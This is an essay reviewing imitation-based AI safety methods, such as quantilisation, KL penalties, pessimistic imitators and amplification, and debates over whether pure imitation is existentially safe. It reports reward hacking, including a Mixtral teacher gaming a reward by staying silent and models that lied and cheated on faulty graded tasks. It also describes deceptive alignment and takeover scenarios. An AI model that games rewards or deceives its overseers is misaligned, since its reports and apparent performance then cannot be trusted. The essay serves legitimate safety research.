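In Reacher, the plausible weights for the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1. The most likely reward and the average reward both happened to make the region slightly attractive, but the PG-BROIL policy avoided it. An equally cautious Pac-Man agent would probably avoid eating ghosts, but only if eating a ghost is one of the listed features, because otherwise no sampled reward can penalise it.

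On the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while the five other algorithms scored between −15.0 and 1.7. But for TrashBot and Boxing, the researchers report results for the best value of λ, which a user couldn't identify without the true reward. They compare PG-BROIL with other algorithms but not with the demonstrators. Training became unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0 did worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2, both on average and in bad cases. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

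### Sampling from the best demonstrated behaviour

Quantilisation protects against harms that nobody has listed. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A q-quantiliser starts from a base distribution D, such as how often people choose each behaviour in some situation. It ranks the behaviours by inferred reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. At q = 1 it copies D, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring behaviour that D produces.

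No behaviour can become more than 1/q times as common:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Suppose people cause some harm in one run in a million, and q is 0.01. In the worst case, all the harmful runs are in the top 1%. They make up 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001 of it, so the quantiliser causes the harm in at most one run in ten thousand. If people never cause the harm, the quantiliser never does either. By the same reasoning, the expected total harm from the quantiliser is at most 1/q times that from people.

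Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns this into a guarantee about the hidden reward. He splits the true return into the part that the learner's reward captures and a part it leaves out, and assumes that the omitted part can only be a loss. If that loss averages at most k points in the demonstrations, then

true return of the quantiliser ≥ its average inferred return − k/q

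Suppose that the demonstrators' inferred returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the omitted losses cost them 1 point on average. Their true average is then 49, and the quantiliser's results are:

| q | Average inferred return | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million harm | Guaranteed true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 50.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 49.0 |
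| 0.2 | 64.0 | 1 in 200,000 | 59.0 |
| 0.1 | 67.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 57.5 |
| 0.01 | 76.7 | 1 in 10,000 | −23.3 |

At q = 0.2 the quantiliser is guaranteed to beat the demonstrators by at least 10 points, which is rare for a learner with a wrong reward. Lowering q further adds little to the inferred return and soon removes the guarantee. But choosing q well requires knowing k, which depends on the hidden reward.

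The assumption that the omitted part is never a benefit also matters. If the demonstrations include both large hidden benefits and large hidden harms, the two can cancel out in the average, and the top fraction may contain mainly the harms. Carey proves that when omitted benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact copying has any guarantee. When harms are limited but benefits aren't, either copying or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than any compromise between them.

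His experiments used recordings of people doing three tasks and gave the learner a deliberately flawed reward. In Hopper, for example, the learner was rewarded for leaning forward, while the true score was based on staying up and moving forward. Cloning only the recordings that scored best on the flawed reward gave an approximate quantiliser. It beat a reinforcement learning agent on all three tasks because the agent exploited the flaw each time. Compared with ordinary cloning, the quantilisers did substantially better only on Hopper at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, so limited data and imperfect cloning can evidently cancel the benefit.

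On long tasks, the limit has to apply to whole runs, because a learner that quantilises each of 20 decisions separately with q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence 10²⁰ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to complete policies and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Even then, a quantiliser can only produce runs that the base distribution might already have produced.

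### Penalising divergence from a clone

A softer limit, common in training language models, lets the policy favour any behaviour but charges for moving away from a clone π₀. Training maximises

E[inferred return] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum over all runs x of π(x) × ln( π(x) / π₀(x) )

in units called nats. If the clone would never do something, the penalty for doing it is infinite. If the clone would do it once in a million runs, a policy that always does it pays

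ln(1 / 0.000001) = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats

so a budget of 14 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain. Spread over an answer of 256 tokens, that is only about 0.05 nats per token.

If a harm occurs in one in a million demonstrations, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes it in at most one in ten thousand runs. The quantiliser's KL divergence from the demonstrations is at most ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats, but another policy within the same limit could cause the harm in 38% of runs. This is because a KL limit constrains only the average log-ratio between the policy's and the demonstrators' probabilities, while quantilisation limits the ratio for every behaviour.

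The penalty also can't distinguish improvements on the demonstrations from exploits of the inferred reward, since a policy cloned from the demonstrations may assign both the same low probability. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that if the reference model assigns two outputs equal probability, the inferred reward alone determines which one training favors.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example in which weakening the penalty first helps and then hurts. A model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a strange answer 2% of the time. The ordinary answers have 90% and 60% chances of being acceptable, and inferred rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The strange answer has only a 40% chance of being acceptable but the highest inferred reward, 0.64. Without training, 74% of answers are acceptable. The formula that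 explained the robot's wrong-drawer failures, with β as the strength of the penalty, gives 82% at β = 0.1 and 85% at β = 0.02, because the better ordinary answer displaces the worse one. At β = 0.005, the strange answer becomes the most common, and the figure drops to 55%. The inferred reward rises throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the drop.

For some rewards, even a tiny KL budget is too large. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the inferred reward can grow without limit at any fixed KL divergence. This happens when the probability of extreme rewards falls too slowly as the rewards get larger. Suppose that a clone produces an output worth a million points once in 10¹² runs. A policy that produces it once in a thousand runs gains an average of 1,000 points per run and diverges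 from the clone by only 0.02 nats.

To fix this, the paper uses Rényi divergence, which gives large ratios more weight. In this example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.8 nats instead of 0.02. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget bounds the inferred reward for a broad class of reward distributions, though the bounded reward can still be wrong.

All these calculations treat the clone as a good policy to stay close to. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) justifies this in its analysis of cloning by assuming that the expert is close to optimal, which leaves little room to outperform the expert.

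### Why a learned imitator is a weak anchor

A model of trustworthy demonstrators may still be untrustworthy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that imitation training and the KL penalty measure divergence in opposite directions. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for ruling out something people do, but hardly at all for allowing something they never do. If a person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a one-in-a-million chance, the imitator's error is about 0.000001 nats. A policy that always takes this action has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

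A careful imitator has to leave such possibilities open, because it can't know what people would do in situations they haven't faced. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators, and any event E that has never happened.
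2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that earn a nearly maximal inferred reward.
3. Both programs fit the past equally well, so no recorded data can favour the first.
4. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits. These cover descriptions of E, the reward and the target return, plus a small constant.
5. The imitator therefore gives such programs at least a 2^−Δ share of its belief, and a policy can switch to their behaviour at a cost of at most 0.69Δ nats.

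If Δ were 20 bits, the share would be about one in a million and the penalty about 14 nats. After the switch, the penalty grows by almost nothing, however long the policy continues, because the imitator now assigns high probability to the new behaviour.

More data helps very little. As the dataset grows, it includes more of the simplest events, so E must be a new event that takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within a modest budget, but not that training will find it. It implies a safety risk only if nearly maximal inferred reward is dangerous, which the researchers argue is often the case.

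They looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy of the model played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher's total divergence from the original model in each conversation was limited to either 10 or 20 nats. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The teacher also removed blank lines to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It behaved this way less consistently with a limit of 10 nats.

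Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, as the theorem would suggest. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though their divergence per token was lower. A language model judge preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89%.

A KL budget of 10 nats would be enough to make a behaviour certain if it occurred in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues suspect that real teachers respond to their students with repeated silence less often than that, though this was not measured in the training data. The policy was therefore probably further from real people than from the model that imitates them. Silence was also easy to find because the reward was crude, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The experiment supports the claim that optimisation can push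 an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour within a small KL budget, but it didn't test whether better imitators are more vulnerable.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. Suppose three models remain plausible, and they give braking a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and swerving 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The imitator brakes with probability 0.7, swerves with probability 0.1, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If any of the models gave swerving a probability of 0, the imitator would too.

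As long as a correct model of the person is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. So for every policy π,

KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ person)

and a policy that stays within its budget is at least as close to the person as the budget requires. The researchers sum up the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

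Someone has to be available to answer the imitator's requests. An earlier theorem guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so requests become rare. But the theorem still allows a probability of 1/√t at step t, which is 1% at step 10,000 and adds up to infinitely many requests. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for realistic tasks. Several separately trained models could replace the full set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

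Even a perfect anchor to human actions would restrict useful behaviour. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria although they could never have produced the steps that led to it, and the anchor penalises those steps along with harmful ones. This suggests that rewards may extrapolate further than behaviour. On the other hand, a learner that can judge which outcomes are good in a new situation may also be able to judge which actions would be normal there, though normal actions aren't always safe. The method could also compare summaries of behaviour as well as individual actions. A teacher who never speaks would then look abnormal, even if each silence looked likely after the last. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits how far a system can surpass people, and aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic" and "decently-superhuman".

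## Is pure imitation safer than going beyond the expert?

Penalties and quantilisers restrain a learner that optimises a reward which may be wrong. A pure imitator has no such reward, because its training aims only at resemblance to people. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system of this kind would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

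1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If somebody did, they would almost certainly not accept human extinction.
3. A program that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner probably imitates humans well, so it probably won't do this.

The conclusion applies to extinction but not to fraud or cruelty, which people do commit and an accurate imitator would copy. It also depends heavily on the imitator being accurate in situations that were never recorded. For example, nobody has ever been in a position to take total control, so there are no recordings of how people would behave there. Some might well take control, though they would usually want to keep other people alive to rule over.

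Ordinary mistakes wouldn't break the argument. If an imitator departs from human behaviour at random in one action in a thousand, and a takeover requires a hundred departures in a row, the chance of that sequence is 10⁻³⁰⁰. A takeover needs errors that serve a common purpose, so a critic has to explain where that purpose would come from. Cohen and Hutter restate and reject six such explanations. Not all of them come from people who think the danger is likely. Christiano, for example, thinks only that his explanation might be correct.

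### A planner inside the imitator

Three of the explanations involve a planner that forms inside the imitator and takes over its behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2008 that accurate prediction requires decisions about where to direct attention. Whatever makes those decisions has accurate prediction as its goal, and most goals are easier to achieve after taking control of humanity's resources.

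Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner acts on a model of what its choices do. In a simple model, a choice affects only the current calculation, while in a more complex one it also affects the outside world, perhaps through a quirk of the hardware. Both models can contain detailed knowledge of Earth, but only the complex one needs a link from the planner's choices to Earth, which the planner has never observed. If learning favours simple explanations, the planner will use the simple model, in which seizing control isn't an option.

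Yudkowsky later argued, in 2023, that a program able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that its planning will reveal the advantages of controlling people. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is a bit lazy and nothing like a search over every possible use of the world's resources. A planning routine also only returns a plan. The imitator can work out how somebody would build computers by sending emails and paying suppliers, without doing either itself.

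The third explanation is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A planner inside a neural network imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in that paper concern reinforcement learning agents. They then give two reasons to doubt that it would happen to an imitator:

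- The planner would have to know that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs change its parameters, and that later outputs will affect the world. None of this helps it predict what a person will do next.
- The network must already contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer. A constant "yes" would do the job equally well, so training should gradually put the planner's parameters to better use.

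They admit the argument about parameters isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated when the planner and the imitating part share parameters.

These replies depend little on accurate imitation in unfamiliar situations and more on what a planner could learn about its own position. Cohen and Hutter assume that the planner never observes the network affecting the world. That assumption becomes doubtful if developers keep training a deployed imitator on new data, because the data will include people's responses to its earlier outputs.

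### A wrong explanation of the data

In the other three explanations, the imitator fits the recordings but has the wrong model of what produced them. David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler description of someone's behaviour than "achieve it as a human would". A learner that adopted the simpler description might pursue the goal by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for its whole dataset, and that a rule under which people act like people except in a few contexts, where they act optimally, would be needlessly complicated. Also, even the most careful human work does not resemble a plan that begins with taking over the world.

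In a story by Gwern Branwen, a text imitator comes to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues it. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors can describe a fictional takeover but can't write a plan that would work in reality, so an accurate imitator of those authors can't either.

Both replies hold only if the imitator preserves human limits in situations that people haven't faced. The reply to Branwen also holds only if the imitator is no more capable than the people it copies. It could be more capable, because a majority vote among imitated players can beat each of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system trained on nearly all written text has broader knowledge than any one person. It could also search faster, write its own tools and run as many copies.

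In Christiano's explanation, a predictor that considers every possible source of its data might include intelligent beings in another world among those sources. These beings would broadcast data identical to ours, hoping that a predictor is simulating them, then insert a deliberate error at a critical moment to serve their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds worth influencing. A hypothesis that specifies our world directly from the same range, without the beings, is simpler and fits the data equally well.

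Suppose that adding the beings takes 30 extra bits of description. The predictor then gives the hypothesis that includes them about a billionth of the weight of the simpler one, and more data of the same kind won't change the ratio. A pure imitator would make the planned mistake about once in a billion opportunities, but a policy trained on a reward could seek it out. Cohen and colleagues identified this weakness in imitators used as anchors.

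Some theory supports the claim that an imitator can be accurate in new situations, but only if it can ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a pessimistic imitator, which asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the paper gives an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. An imitator trained once on a fixed set of recordings has no such guarantee.

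### Whether imitators can compete

A safe system doesn't protect anyone if developers abandon it for a more capable one. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) therefore judges proposals on two kinds of competitiveness as well as on safety. Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI to do. He points out that doing nothing is quite safe but doesn't help, because other developers carry on as before.

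Pure imitation may not perform well enough. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect an imitator to surpass the people it copies, and suggests asking a model to predict people who might exist under other conditions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that imitation needs demonstrations from experts, whereas non-experts can often judge results, and that recorded actions may reveal too little about the thinking behind them. It argues that imitation is unlikely to compete in the long run, but that imitators could serve as research assistants and help develop other safety methods.

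Systems that only imitate people might be very productive assistants. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do about 27 years of one person's work in a day. That could be enough for a large body of routine research, but not for a problem that needs an idea none of the imitated people could have.

If rivals gain an advantage by training on rewards, a developer will be tempted to do the same. The safety argument then no longer applies, because the system is no longer trained only to imitate. Cohen and Hutter agree, and they want regulators to restrict highly competent long-term planners, which they consider a serious extinction risk, without heavily burdening imitators. The competitiveness objection therefore doesn't undermine their reasoning about imitators, but it casts doubt on whether the most capable systems will be imitators.

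### Copying someone who keeps learning

People are useful partly because they can spend months mastering a subject. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a practical imitator can't copy this process. Suppose a transformer is trained on a recording of a game-playing program that improves by updating its weights over a million rounds. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue. It may play as well as the program did at some point in the recording, but Byrnes doesn't think it could reproduce the next million rounds of improvement. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate someone who has just spent a month studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how that person would go on to build a new field over several years.

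Readers of the essay objected that a model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes replies that notes on a wholly unfamiliar subject are like an advanced textbook, which a model with fixed weights has to make sense of afresh every time it reads it. One reader reported that a small network, trained to copy 50 steps of a simple learning algorithm, kept learning up to step 100. That is some evidence against a complete barrier, though the task was far easier than mastering a new science. Byrnes adds that his argument concerns imitation and doesn't rule out language models becoming superintelligent.

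In a debate about a safety plan based on Cohen and Hutter's argument, Byrnes said that an imitator with fixed weights cannot keep learning as humans do. If developers add a process that keeps changing the weights, he said, the system is no longer a pure imitator, and the process may train away the behaviour that made it safe, as happens to his Pac-Man agent.

The plan's defender answered that imitation could supply the learning too, if better algorithms copied people faithfully over longer periods. The two sides discussed training a network on the record of a chess program improving to grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500, then testing whether the network could continue the improvement to 3500 without further training. Both expected an ordinary present-day network to fail, but the defender thought a future imitation learner could succeed. But the longer such a learner ran, the further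 it would get from any recorded person. Nobody knows how someone would think after a thousand years of study, so there would be nothing to check the imitation against.

### When the learner can't do what people do

A less exotic problem arises when the learner's abilities differ from the demonstrator's. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot can stack them only by taking ten seconds, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. If the robot always fails, it matches an independent attempt by the person 5% of the time. If it always succeeds slowly, it never matches. The KL divergence from the person's behaviour gives the same ranking:

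- Always failing: ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats
- Succeeding slowly, even occasionally: infinite, because the person never does this

By these measures, a system imitates best by failing every time, although the person would much prefer that it succeed slowly. Christiano concludes that mimicry doesn't guarantee that a system "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that people wouldn't want such a guarantee anyway.

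Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has a similar weakness when the learner can't match the expert. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the agent can't learn to do. The algorithm may infer that collecting stars distinguishes the human from the agent, and the agent may then try to collect stars and score very few points.

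Christiano's remedy is for the demonstrator to adapt. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a human and an AI attempt the same task, and an evaluator guesses which is which. The AI tries to pass as the human. The human must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass as the AI, for example by ignoring the stars. Only the human chooses actions for their results, which he thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. However, the AI learns only what both of them can do in the same way, so if the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, it learns neither.

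### Helping people set a higher standard

Christiano thinks mimicry need not stop at human level, because demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. Hubinger describes a version called imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the current model. The improved model then becomes the person's assistant, and the process repeats.

Suppose a person answers each question by asking the assistant three smaller ones. The first assistant imitates one unaided person, the next imitates a group of four, and later ones imitate groups of 13 and 40. After ten rounds, the assistant imitates a group of 88,573 people. This helps only if people can break hard problems into easier ones. If a problem needs an insight that no such group would have, Hubinger says, the method won't be competitive. Errors also accumulate. If all 40 people must be right and each is right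 99% of the time, the group succeeds only 67% of the time.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, aims to give people knowledge that a machine has found in data. In its main example, people have labelled photographs of dogs, but those who must label a new set don't know the breeds. Every husky in the labelled set is standing on snow, while some in the new set are on grass. An ordinary classifier may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". The proposal works differently:

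1. People judge how plausible various written instructions are, and how likely each label is if the instructions are right. Models learn to imitate these judgements.
2. A search finds the instructions z with the highest score: ln P(z) + the sum of ln P(label | photo, z) over the labelled photos.
3. People use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos.
4. A model learns from those labels and handles the rest.

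Here P is the probability that people would assign. They would find "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" much more plausible than a rule about white pixels, so the husky description scores higher when both fit the photos equally well. The labellers can then recognise breeds they didn't know before, and they can inspect what the search has found before anyone relies on it.

Enough data can still outweigh people's sense of plausibility. If they consider the sensible rule 1,000 times more plausible than a snow rule, it starts 6.9 points ahead. A snow rule that makes each label just 1% more likely would overtake it after about 700 photos.

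The proposal is a research idea rather than a working algorithm. The instructions might be too long to read, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may be very hard to put into words. One alternative is a neural network with notes explaining what each part detects. People would then have to check that a part labelled "husky detector" wasn't detecting snow.

### Whether goals extend further than behaviour

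Imitative generalisation relies on people recognising a good explanation that they couldn't have found. The case for inferring rewards is similar. A beginner can confirm a checkmate without being able to find the thirty moves leading to it. The goal "checkmate the opponent" also applies in positions that nobody has reached, where a record of past moves gives no direct guidance. Christiano's *Learn policies or goals?* discusses the related view that the simplest description of a policy is often a goal combined with a model of the world.

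Chess is an unusually favourable case, because the rules define winning and nothing outside the board affects the result. With a new medicine, a doctor may recognise that a patient has recovered but miss a side effect that appears ten years later. The feeding robot in Tien and colleagues' experiments had a reward that worked in front of the face but failed behind it. So a goal can guide behaviour beyond what was recorded only as far as people can recognise both success and the harm that may come with it. Some rules of behaviour may extend further, such as "Ask before doing anything irreversible", which is useful even when nobody can judge the outcome in advance.

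The learner also has to infer the goal from imperfect behaviour. Christiano says it "remains to be seen" whether inverse reinforcement learning can separate people's goals from their errors well enough to outperform those people. He prefers to train a system to take actions its overseer would approve of. Such a system could use an inferred goal as a guide and depart from it when people would object to the consequences. Its decisions would be only as good as the overseer's judgement, so Christiano would give the overseer AI assistance.

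### Imitation and reward in language models

Current language models combine the two approaches. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text written mostly by people. Later training rewards it for answers that people or other models prefer, and for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Cohen and colleagues describe the leading models as reinforcement learning agents that are penalized for departing from a purely predictive model. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore applies to the pretrained model but not to the final model.

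How much this matters depends on how far the later training changes the model. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competence to imitation. He illustrates this with rough guesses for the chance that a model produces a correct answer to a hard proof problem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on preferences | 1% |
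| After training on checkable answers | 30% |

On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement in this example. But the later stages make success 300 times as likely, so a small share of the optimisation can change behaviour a lot. Byrnes says his estimate may stop holding if training on checkable answers grows enough, and that concern about deception should then increase too.

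According to Byrnes, pretraining on human text makes a model that will stay pleasant much more likely than one that would turn on people if it had the chance. Training on preferences selects for pleasant behaviour, which both kinds of model show, so it doesn't change their relative likelihood. He worries about training on checkable answers, which selects for success by any available means and which he expects to make the second kind relatively more likely. He reports that early versions of this training contained faulty tasks that models could pass by lying and cheating, and that models did so. Developers can repair those tasks, but he doubts that this will remove the underlying incentive, because a model can often score higher by working out what the grader checks than by doing what the developers intended.
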